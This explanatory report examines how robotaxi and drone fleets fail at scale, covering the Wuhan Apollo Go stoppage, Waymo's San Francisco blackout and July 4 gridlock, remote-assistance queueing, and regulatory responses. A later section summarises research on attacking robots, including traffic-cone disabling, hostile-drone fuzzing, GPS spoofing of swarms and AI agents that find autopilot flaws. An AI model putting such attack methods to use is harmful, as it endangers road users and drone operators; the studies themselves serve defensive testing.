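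Tandon and colleagues include this crash in a table of stopping incidents, but the car dragged the woman when it moved again after stopping. The software had misjudged what happened and chose a manoeuvre that would have been reasonable for a different event. A simpler rule, that the car stays still after an impact until a person has checked the cameras, would probably have prevented the dragging. But that rule would also leave cars in live lanes after every minor bump, and it works only if the car can contact someone to check the cameras.

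### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan, a large city in central China. Zhang (2026) reported in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that traffic police began receiving calls at about 8:57 pm and sent officers to deal with the cars alongside Apollo Go's staff. Some of the cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

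About 100 cars stopped. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes the figure of "at least 100" to a traffic officer speaking in a video, while a later Chinese article gives 80 to 100. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so many others kept going or were not on the road that night.

Some passengers got out by themselves. Others stayed inside because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

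*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but Lu thought it too dangerous to step out into the traffic.

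Police reported no injuries. Luck was probably part of the reason, since Wang mentions videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stopped robotaxis.

### What caused the stop?

In a preliminary finding, police attributed the stop to a "system malfunction", or "system failure" in some translations. They gave no further details, and the phrase could cover the software in the cars, Baidu's servers or the network between them.

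*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal risk strategy and stopped them where they were. The article cites no source for this. Zhu Xichan, a Tongji University professor whom Wang interviewed soon after the failure, also thought a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once.

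Zhu's argument has some force, but a bug in the cars' shared software could also have stopped many of them at once. The messages in the cars leave the cause unclear too. The message in Lu's car gave the network as the cause, while another passenger's screen showed a "driving system malfunction". Zhu said that cars in this situation should ideally pull over to the roadside. Lu said that his car moved off the main carriageway after the emergency call system responded. If so, its motors and steering still worked, and it may have been able to pull over much earlier.

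The cause was still under investigation on 1 April, and neither the police nor Baidu appears to have published a fuller finding since. A lost cloud connection is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. Even if correct, it would not explain why the connection broke or why Baidu's engineers had chosen to make the vehicles respond by stopping in the lane.

### How China responded

Chinese regulators soon stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities. Three national agencies met officials from the cities concerned and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. The authorities also suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan. Its rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their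 existing services were running normally.

Permits were available again by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Accounts of the Wuhan service differ. 凤凰网 wrote on 9 July that most of Baidu's cars there were still under covers in remote car parks. On 15 July, 김 (2026) wrote in South Korea's Electronic Times that Baidu was resuming service in stages (*우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*). Both could be true if the first stages involved only a few cars.

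According to Chinese commentators cited in the same Korean article, stopping may be the right response for one car, but dozens of cars stopping at once are a hazard for the whole city's traffic. This applies well beyond Wuhan. Engineers who test one car at a time could approve the response without seeing the problem.

China's industry ministry was already preparing a mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles. Lexiscn's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) reports that the ministry asked for comments on a near-final draft in June. 凤凰网 describes a clause in this draft that is directly relevant to the suspected cause of the Wuhan failure. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's on-board system must carry out a reasonable control strategy and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

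The government issued the final standard on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial online guide, summarises its main requirement as driving at least as safely as a qualified and attentive driver. The summary does not mention the clause on lost communication, so the final wording may differ from the draft.

A rule like the one in the draft would help with only some kinds of failure. A car that has lost only its radio link can still find the roadside with its own sensors, but a car whose driving computer has crashed may only be able to brake. And if stopping in the lane counts as a "reasonable" strategy, a fleet could comply with the rule and still repeat what happened in Wuhan.

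Shanghai has tried to shorten the wait instead. According to the guide, rules in force there since 30 October 2026 require operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. In the invented example above, a 15-minute wait in the lane carries a collision risk of 0.15%, compared with 1.2% for two hours, but this is still more than five times the risk of pulling over. Staff may also struggle to meet the limit if the stopped cars have blocked the roads.

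### Old information or no movement

A machine that loses contact must either act on the last information it received or wait for newer information. This choice is easier for a robotaxi because its cameras and other sensors keep working without a radio link. Only information from elsewhere goes out of date, such as road closures, the positions of other machines and advice from remote staff.

Information goes out of date at different speeds. A report that a bridge is closed for the month is still useful after an hour. But if a remote worker looks at a picture from a car moving at 30 mph and replies three seconds later that the junction is clear, the car has already travelled 40 metres and a cyclist may have entered the junction. Such advice is safe only if the car checks it against its own sensors before acting on it.

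Drones that avoid each other by exchanging positions face a stricter limit. If two drones were d metres apart at their last exchange and can approach each other at no more than v metres per second, a collision is impossible for as long as

v · t < d

where t is the time in seconds since that exchange. Two drones that can each fly at 10 metres per second have a v of 20. If they were 100 metres apart when the link failed, they can fly on for just under five seconds without any possibility of a collision. After that, each drone has to detect the other with its own sensors or follow a rule that they agreed beforehand, such as moving to different heights.

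A machine that loses contact can wait to avoid acting on old information, but this makes sense only if contact is likely to return and the machine is somewhere it can acceptably stay. Kröger and Brettin list dead spots, where there is no radio coverage, among the reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car that stops in a dead spot to wait for a signal may wait indefinitely, because it would have to move to get one.

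The rules for restarting can prolong a stop. Kröger and Brettin cite an international standard, ISO 23793-1, under which a car may resume its trip after a minimal risk condition only with human involvement. If nobody is in the car and an operator has to approve the restart by radio, a car that stopped because it lost contact can't restart until contact returns, even if nothing else is wrong. European Union rules also allow a car to leave the condition after its self-checks confirm that the cause is gone.

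A car that loses its link could also keep driving in a limited way, rather than carrying on as normal or waiting. Kröger and Brettin discuss research on restricted operating domains, in which a car with reduced abilities may still drive, but only under easier conditions, such as at lower speed. A car without a link could, for example, leave a ring road at the next exit. The operator can prepare by storing suitable stopping places in every car while the link works. But an empty car would then be driving through traffic with nobody able to intervene, and few regulators would accept that unless the operator could show that the car handles such trips reliably.

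Kröger and Brettin studied privately owned cars, where a passenger can sometimes help, rather than robotaxis. They still conclude that outside assistance looks indispensable, at least in the early years. Their remote operator needs reliable live data and a stable radio connection, and a communication failure removes both.

### Unfamiliar situations in new places

A minimal risk manoeuvre begins only if the car's software detects that something is wrong. In surroundings the designers did not foresee, the software may miss the problem or respond to it too weakly.

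In April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, responded too weakly to floodwater when it slowed but did not stop. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek. Stopping in the lane would have been the right choice here, although it caused the danger in Wuhan.

Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from such water by narrowing their operational design domain. It restricted operation during intense rain and limited access to areas where flash floods might occur. This is quick and probably effective, but it makes the service less available in bad weather. In mid-May the company was still working on a full software remedy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

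That article reported Waymo service in ten major cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the number had reached 15 by August and that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. In The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*, a Carnegie Mellon University expert expects companies to find more such "edge cases" as they expand.

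Experience in one city is a limited guide to the next, and a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, helps explain why. If a fleet has recorded N unusual events, and n₁ types of event have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is roughly n₁/N. With 100,000 recorded events and 50 types seen only once, that chance is about 1 in 2,000. But the estimate assumes that future events come from the same mix of roads, weather and people as past ones. A new city changes the mix, so a figure calculated from Phoenix could be far too low for San Antonio.

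Roadworks move from week to week, so even a city where a company already operates can also become unfamiliar. Waymo issued a recall earlier in 2026 after robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In San Francisco, where Waymo has operated for years, a robotaxi carrying a couple sped through a construction zone while police chased it.

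The problem returned in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. A few days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. Workers can arrange cones and temporary signs in many ways, so an update that handles the recorded cases may not handle the next one.

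These 11 incidents are few compared with the number of rides. At more than 500,000 paid rides a week, Waymo would have completed nearly three million in the same period, or more than 250,000 per incident. But many of those rides never used a freeway, and only some of the rest came near a closed lane. Judging how well the software handles closures would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars approached and correctly avoided.

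## What happens when a whole fleet needs help at once?

When a robotaxi's software can't determine how to proceed, the car can often avoid a long stop by sending a question to a remote assistant. A small team can support a large fleet this way because cars rarely need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of Waymo's cars to send the same question within a few hours.

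### The San Francisco blackout, hour by hour

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so the car stops, takes its turn and crosses. In some cases the car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe, and it stays where it is until the answer arrives.

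Some signals were out as early as noon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments, describes at least one exception. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for the units behind them. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to its depot because some of its own facilities had lost power.

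At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo car. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers at 5:28 pm, and called again at 5:55 pm to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

Fire crews went to another fire at 5:32 pm. Dispatchers sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area and repeated it five minutes later, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire department's units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

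Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. The city received the most reports after that, between 6 and 8 pm. Ending the rides did not clear the streets, since hundreds of cars may still have had to park or drive back past the same dark traffic signals. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

### What the counts measure

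Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the area during those 11 hours, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

In its summary of a March 2026 hearing held by city supervisors, the county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops. The area had 829 cars, which stopped nearly twice each on average. SFCTA also reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage.

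Waymo cautioned that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Some may have resulted from congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or ordinary events such as a crowded merge. The company added that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received.

This caveat is reasonable. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings, and the true rate must have been lower. But Waymo's answer to the commission gives no count for an ordinary Saturday, and the company claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. The city and the public therefore can't work out how many stops the blackout added. Waymo also counts waiting behind another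 stationary vehicle as a routine cause, but if that vehicle was a robotaxi with an unanswered request, the stop was a consequence of the blackout.

SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on Saturday 20 December, compared with six on the Saturday before, an ordinary day. It counted each incident once, however many people called about it. A quarter of the 42 incidents involved several cars. In seven, stopped Waymo cars blocked vehicles of Muni, San Francisco's public transport service, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

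These figures are probably too low, because transit controllers and emergency crews had more urgent work than filling in reports. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four. But the city concedes that it can't fully separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the outage. Its emergency line took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

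Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One person spent 53 minutes on the line. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. Something similar had happened in June 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

At the March hearing, Waymo attributed the slow hotline answers to the same surge that had delayed its replies to the cars. So the blackout overloaded both the people who could free a stuck car and the people an ambulance crew would call about it.

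### How a small overload becomes a long queue

Waymo has published too little information to reconstruct the actual queue, but invented numbers can show how one forms. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and, from 5 pm, they receive 24 a minute. The backlog then grows by four requests every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
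| 15 | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 120 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 220 | 11 minutes |

After 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend its service, 220 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a request now will wait 11 minutes. The backlog has grown this large even though staff could answer five requests for every six that arrived.

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests drop to 16 a minute at 5:55 pm, staff reduce the queue by four cars a minute and clear it by 6:50 pm. A delay like this could help explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension, although people may also have waited before reporting a stationary car.

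The example exaggerates how fast the queue grows, because a waiting car doesn't reach any more dark signals and so sends no new requests about them. The difference would be noticeable in a fleet of a few hundred cars.

Waymo's spare capacity depended on how many assistants were on duty. A figure of about 70 has circulated, but Waymo's account of the blackout to the commission doesn't include a staff number. According to SFCTA, the company's representatives at the March hearing declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when capacity would increase.

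Operators of large fleets have a sound statistical reason to keep proportionally little capacity in reserve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet sends an average of 10 requests a minute, each unrelated to the others. The count typically varies by about √10, or roughly three, so a team that can answer 20 a minute, twice the average, will receive more than that in only about one minute in 600. A fleet ten times as large sends an average of 100 requests a minute, and the count typically varies by about √100, or 10. A team that can answer 130 a minute, only 30% above the average, is overloaded about as rarely.

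Suppose a blackout raises requests by half in both fleets. The small fleet sends 15 a minute, and its staff can cope. The large one sends 150 a minute to people who can answer 130, so its queue grows by 20 cars every minute. The saving in staff was safe only while requests were unrelated, and a blackout causes many of them at once. The formulas for spare machines have the same weakness when a shared fault strikes.

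### When waiting cars block other cars

Smith noticed in images from the evening of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car waiting for help in a traffic lane holds up the vehicles behind it, and a robotaxi stuck there may soon need help too.

This feedback can keep a queue growing even when the original problem has eased. Suppose staff can still answer 20 requests a minute, and dark signals now produce only 18. With short waits, there would be no queue. But suppose waits are already long, and each waiting car causes an average of 0.2 further requests from cars stuck behind it. Those cars hold up others in turn, so the total per minute is

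18 · (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 18 / (1 − 0.2) = 22.5

The cars then send more questions than staff can answer, although the signals alone would not have overloaded the staff. To end the overload, the operator has to add staff, take cars off the street or reduce the number of questions the cars send.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Suppose one car is waiting for help to cross a junction, and another car, also waiting for help, is blocking its exit lane. Both can leave if staff answer the blocking car first. If they answer the crossing car first, it still can't move and may have to send another request later.

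Smith argues that such choices are difficult when a company's system treats each car as independent. He suggests that poor sorting of requests could cause spiralling delays, longer than a lack of staff alone would cause. He was speculating, because Waymo had not yet published its explanation. Waymo later confirmed a backlog and told the March hearing that it had since set up a kind of triage for operational problems.

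### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. According to its blog post, they had worked in smaller outages. Once the fleet had grown, the same requests contributed to congestion, and Waymo said it was adapting them to the fleet's current size.

By 30 January 2026, less than six weeks after the blackout, the company had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. In the hypothetical queue above, an operator that stopped the queue from growing after 15 minutes would have 60 cars waiting instead of 220.

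Waymo can also now mark a region as having a blackout. This gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. If it let the cars in the example settle a quarter of their questions on their own, requests would fall from 24 a minute to 18 and no queue would form. Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at unlit traffic lights.

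This probably removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a safety check for cases where the software was unsure, just when junctions are at their most chaotic. Waymo says its cars recognised dead signals in the vast majority of situations that day. Judging the tradeoff also requires knowing how often remote assistants told a car not to go, and why. If they almost always confirmed the car's own plan, dropping the check makes little difference to safety.

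The remedy also depends on a message from the company. A car that had already lost its link wouldn't receive the message and couldn't send a request for help. In San Francisco many cars evidently stayed in contact. In a larger disaster the radio network might fail too, leaving the fleet cut off, as Baidu's cars in Wuhan may have been.

### A second jam, on the Fourth of July

Marking blackouts doesn't help with other kinds of disruption. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). This time some of the cars ran out of charge.

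A Waymo spokesperson blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures for the stalled robotaxis. *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some cars drove away once the traffic cleared, but others drained their batteries while idling, and crews had to tow them. One resident said he sat in traffic for two hours. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo staff and local authorities needed several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars.

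A traffic jam drains the batteries of all the robotaxis stuck in it at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stationary robotaxi uses 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, and that the charge left in the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 60 kilowatt-hours. After two hours, each car has used up to 6 kilowatt-hours and a tenth of them are empty. After four hours, a fifth are empty. Normally, a car with a low battery would drive to a charger in time, but in a jam it can't get there and its battery keeps draining.

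During the blackout, nearly all the stopped cars could drive on, many of them presumably as soon as somebody answered their requests for help. A car with a flat battery is harder to remove because it needs a tow truck, which has to get through the traffic that the car is holding up.

SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a San Francisco Chronicle report about a disabled Waymo car near the Presidio. Other robotaxis lined up behind it instead of driving around it. Human drivers behind them gradually realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook the cars one at a time. The backup reached far into the park.

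Unlike the blackout, the fireworks were scheduled in advance. An operator can fully charge its cars before such an evening and keep most of them away from the crowd, but it can't plan for closures that police order on the spot. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that Waymo pointed to other big events its cars had served successfully, including football World Cup matches. So large crowds don't always cause such a jam, but the company has not explained in detail why this one did.

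### Who should plan for the next emergency?

Waymo told the commission in January that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address. It said it had already found the improvements that would prevent a repeat, and that it had incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call.

The city disagreed, and SFMTA asked the commission to work with the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits to drive, to require every operator to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet. Operators would have to consult local agencies on the plan, test it with them in exercises and revise it whenever the fleet or its service area grew. If a city asked, they would also have to report where, how often and for how long their cars had stopped.

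The argument for tying the plan to fleet size is that a larger fleet would need more help from people on the street. Crews retrieved about 63 cars during the blackout. If the same share of a fleet five times as large got stuck, crews would have to retrieve more than 300, on streets that those cars had helped to block. The city was also concerned about bigger emergencies. After an earthquake, fires may break out while damaged roads leave few evacuation routes, and a car stopped on one of them would be a far more serious problem than the stopped cars were in December.

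Robotics experts Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University took a similar view in a news report carried by the Cyprus Mail, saying that fleets above a certain size should have to meet extra permit conditions. Koopman wanted proof that an operator could handle an earthquake, and Cummings wanted federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Backup staff would have shortened the queue in December, but they can't help cars that have lost their connection or run out of charge. Smith therefore wants emergency planning to cover lost communications and overwhelmed retrieval crews as well as overwhelmed assistants.

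The San Francisco Taxi Workers' Alliance, whose members compete with robotaxis, went further in its filing. It argued that the technology can't yet cope with disasters and called for a limit on the number of robotaxis for the foreseeable future.

Waymo can fairly claim that it fixed the immediate problem faster than any regulator could have written a rule, but a different problem occurred in July. The city's plans would be more general, but they could become mere paperwork if nobody could check them against what the cars do, so the dispute over data may matter more than the plans themselves. Waymo voluntarily released its total number of stops while maintaining its claim that such data are confidential. The city still doesn't know where the cars stopped or for how long, which it would need to know to test a plan.

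The commission has not yet settled the dispute. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a draft by the commissioner in charge of the proceeding, covers exemptions, the reinstatement of suspended permits, airports, new vehicle types and the public description of where and when robotaxis may operate. The draft, dated 4 September, has no legal force unless the commission votes for it, which could happen on 8 October at the earliest. Even if adopted unchanged, it would give operators no new duty to write emergency plans. The only issue left in this first stage is whether children may ride alone, so emergency planning would have to come up later in the proceeding, which stays open.

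Meanwhile, in August the commission cleared Waymo to operate across 18 counties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). This will eventually more than triple the company's service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, though Waymo said the expansion would be gradual.

San Francisco has little power over robotaxis, so after the July jam Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for state standards. KQED reports that he wants companies to prove, before they deploy their cars, that they can handle the crowds and shifting traffic of major events. The state can act quickly when it sees an immediate danger, as it did with the freeway ban in November, but that ban does not address emergency planning. It stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action,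 according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

California lawmakers have also considered deadlines. According to an analysis published by the state legislature, the bill SB 1246 would require an operator to move a car that blocks a traffic lane or an emergency route within five minutes of detecting the obstruction, or within 30 minutes if the car needs a tow or a field crew. In the invented queue above, the wait for an answer exceeds five minutes once the surge has lasted 25 minutes. To meet the deadline, that operator would need more staff in reserve or would have to reduce the number of requests within those 25 minutes.

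## How does a deliberate opponent change the odds of failure?

San Francisco's two jams were unintended. A substation fire started one and a fireworks crowd started the other. An operator can use past records to estimate how often such events are likely to happen, but those records are a much poorer guide when somebody wants the machines to fail.

### Chance failure and chosen failure

Suppose an unusual arrangement of objects beside the road makes a robotaxi brake hard needlessly, and a car meets one by chance once in ten million miles. A fleet of 2,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day will meet one about every 50 days, and the engineers may sensibly work on more frequent faults first. Then someone discovers the trigger and sets it up beside a busy road. Ten cars may brake there in one evening, as many as the fleet would see by chance in about 500 days. The rate of one in ten million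 miles is still correct for ordinary driving.

Let p(x) be how often a car meets condition x per mile of ordinary driving, and f(x) the probability that it fails when it does. The ordinary failure rate per mile is

Σ p(x) · f(x), summed over all conditions x

A trigger with a tiny p(x) adds almost nothing to this sum, even if the car fails every time the trigger occurs. But an opponent chooses the condition, so p(x) no longer matters. The chance of failure becomes f(x) for the worst condition the opponent can find and create.

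Two fleets with the same failure record can therefore differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to an opponent. One fleet may often encounter a condition that causes a failure once in 1,000 encounters, while the other very rarely encounters a condition that always causes one. An opponent who reproduces the first condition will usually achieve nothing, but one who reproduces the second will succeed every time. Because the machines in a fleet are identical, an opponent who finds the trigger once can use it against all of them.

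The limits on an opponent are the effort of finding and creating the trigger for a failure and the risk of getting caught. Sometimes that effort is very small.

### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023 the San Francisco anti-car group Safe Street Rebel published videos of people disabling Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. The car stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. Waymo called the protest vandalism. A few weeks later, state regulators voted to let both companies expand their paid services.

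Cones almost never end up on car bonnets in ordinary driving, so no mileage record would have revealed this problem. The protest was a simple case of what Scharre calls behavioral hacking, because the protesters only had to know how the cars would respond.

The weakness is also hard to fix. An object on the bonnet may mean that the car has hit something or that its sensors are partly blocked, so stopping is a defensible response. A car that drove off could drop the cone in front of a cyclist or injure the person who had just put it there. If an operator removed the safety rule that the protesters exploited, its cars would become more dangerous for everyone else.

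### Automated searches for weaknesses in swarms

The protesters worked by hand, but researchers have automated the search for weaknesses in drone swarms. They use fuzzing, which tests software by giving it many varied inputs and watching for failures.

*SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. It added a hostile drone to simulations of four research algorithms for swarms that navigate, search or rescue. The hostile drone flew near the others without ramming them, and the software varied the drone's position and way of interfering between runs. A mission counted as a failure if a drone in the swarm crashed into an obstacle or another member, or if the mission took more than twice its usual time.

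To guide the search, Jung and colleagues also ran altered versions of each mission to estimate how much the hostile drone had influenced each member of the swarm. They changed the next run only slightly if the last one had produced a new pattern of influence, and a lot if the pattern was familiar.

Testing each algorithm for 24 hours with a hostile drone exposed 42 distinct failures in total, and the algorithms' developers confirmed all of them. One search algorithm assigned tasks by having drones bid for them, but it didn't exclude crashed drones. A crashed drone could win a task, and the swarm then waited for it indefinitely. An accidental crash would have exposed this bug too, but the hostile drone triggered it during testing.

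Jung and colleagues also wrote fixes and ran the search again, which few such studies do. Each fix removed the flaw it targeted, but some conflicted. In the navigation algorithm, one fix made the drones wait for slower members and another made them avoid obstacles more actively, and together they often left the swarm stuck. The combined fixes reduced the failed runs from 1,554 to 104, and after further tuning, a 24-hour search found none. Across the four algorithms, the combined fixes added 2% to 11% overhead.

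These were research programs, and only four of the 46 that Jung and colleagues obtained were suitable for the test. The results show that an opponent can find such flaws quickly, but not how common they are in commercial swarms.

SwarmFuzz, a tool by Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), simulates GPS spoofing, in which a false signal replaces the real one, against one drone in a swarm. The attack requires no hostile drone and makes the targeted drone report a position that is wrong by up to 10 metres, an error too small for most detectors to flag.

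The false position can make a different drone crash. Each drone balances the pull of its destination, the push of nearby obstacles and the pull of its neighbours. If a neighbour seems to drift away, the pull towards it grows. When a drone is passing an obstacle, the extra pull can outweigh the obstacle's push and steer the drone into the obstacle. Investigators examining the crashed drone would find that its GPS had worked correctly.

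In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026), no mission ended in a collision without an attack. When the researchers chose the target and the timing of the GPS spoofing at random, they found a successful attack in 8% of missions with five drones. When they used the tool SwarmFuzz to guide the choice, they found one in 49%.

The next table shows the share of missions in which each tool found a successful attack, for a position error of 10 metres. Each figure comes from 100 simulated missions. Vicsek and Olfati-Saber are widely cited swarm algorithms.

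| Tool and algorithm | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 tool, Vicsek | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| 2026 tool, Vicsek | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| 2023 tool, Olfati-Saber | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2026 tool, Olfati-Saber | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The Olfati-Saber algorithm was vulnerable, but anyone who had tested it with the older tool would have concluded that it was safe, because the tool searched in the wrong way. One search that finds no vulnerability is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is safe from an opponent, who may have a better search method.

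Larger swarms were easier to attack, but they were also more crowded because all the swarms started within the same area. Yao and colleagues attribute the effect to crowding, so a large swarm with more room might do better. They suggest checking GPS against other sensors and allowing for sensor errors when tuning the algorithm, but they tested neither remedy. Their simulations left out wind, and they assumed an attacker who knows the swarm's route and algorithm.

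Two other recent studies took the search from simulation to real drones. In *RSFuzz* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues again used a hostile drone. They calculated that the 2022 method would need 26,600 extra simulations for each test of a 15-drone rescue mission. Their method measures how close the swarm is to breaking its rules on spacing, speed and progress, and sends the hostile drone towards the member with the most influence on the others. On three algorithms, it was on average about 18% more effective and 38% more efficient than earlier methods, and the researchers reproduced some of the failures with small real drones. In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), Yeke, Pant and colleagues tested two collision-avoidance algorithms and found five design flaws. A single piece of false data could push robots off course or make them collide.

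### Opponents who adapt

When a method stops working, an opponent can look for another. Kott and Stump (2019) wrote in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* that military robots would have to operate in "an intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous world". They expected both sides to change tactics continually, so the machines would have to learn from very few examples.

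The war in Ukraine has shown how fast such changes can happen. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the US Congress in 2024 that a GPS-guided artillery shell was about 70% effective when Ukraine first used it, but only about 6% effective six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. If effectiveness fell by the same proportion each day, it halved about every 12 days, so the results of a month-long trial would have been out of date by the time they were published.

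Drones have gone through similar cycles. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In 2024 Russian units began using drones steered through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, and Ukraine soon fielded its own. Even so, Watling and Reynolds reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

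The drone figures count jamming together with gunfire, pilot error and faulty parts, so they show how hostile the setting is more than how fast either side adapts. The shell figures are better evidence of adaptation, though they come from one witness. Robotaxi companies face much weaker opponents than armies do, but their reliability figures can also go out of date if someone finds a new way to interfere with the cars.

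### AI systems that look for flaws

Until recently, finding a flaw in a robot's software took an expert a lot of time. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, automated much of this work for PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots that many drones use. One AI agent reads the code and suggests possible flaws. A second agent writes a test for each flaw and runs it in a simulator, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted fault.

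The agents suggested 428 possible flaws. The researchers set aside 235 because testing them required equipment such as a camera mount or a winch. Of the other 193, the agents rejected 46 and reported 147. Two human experts then threw out 40 false alarms and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105 real flaws that nobody had reported before.

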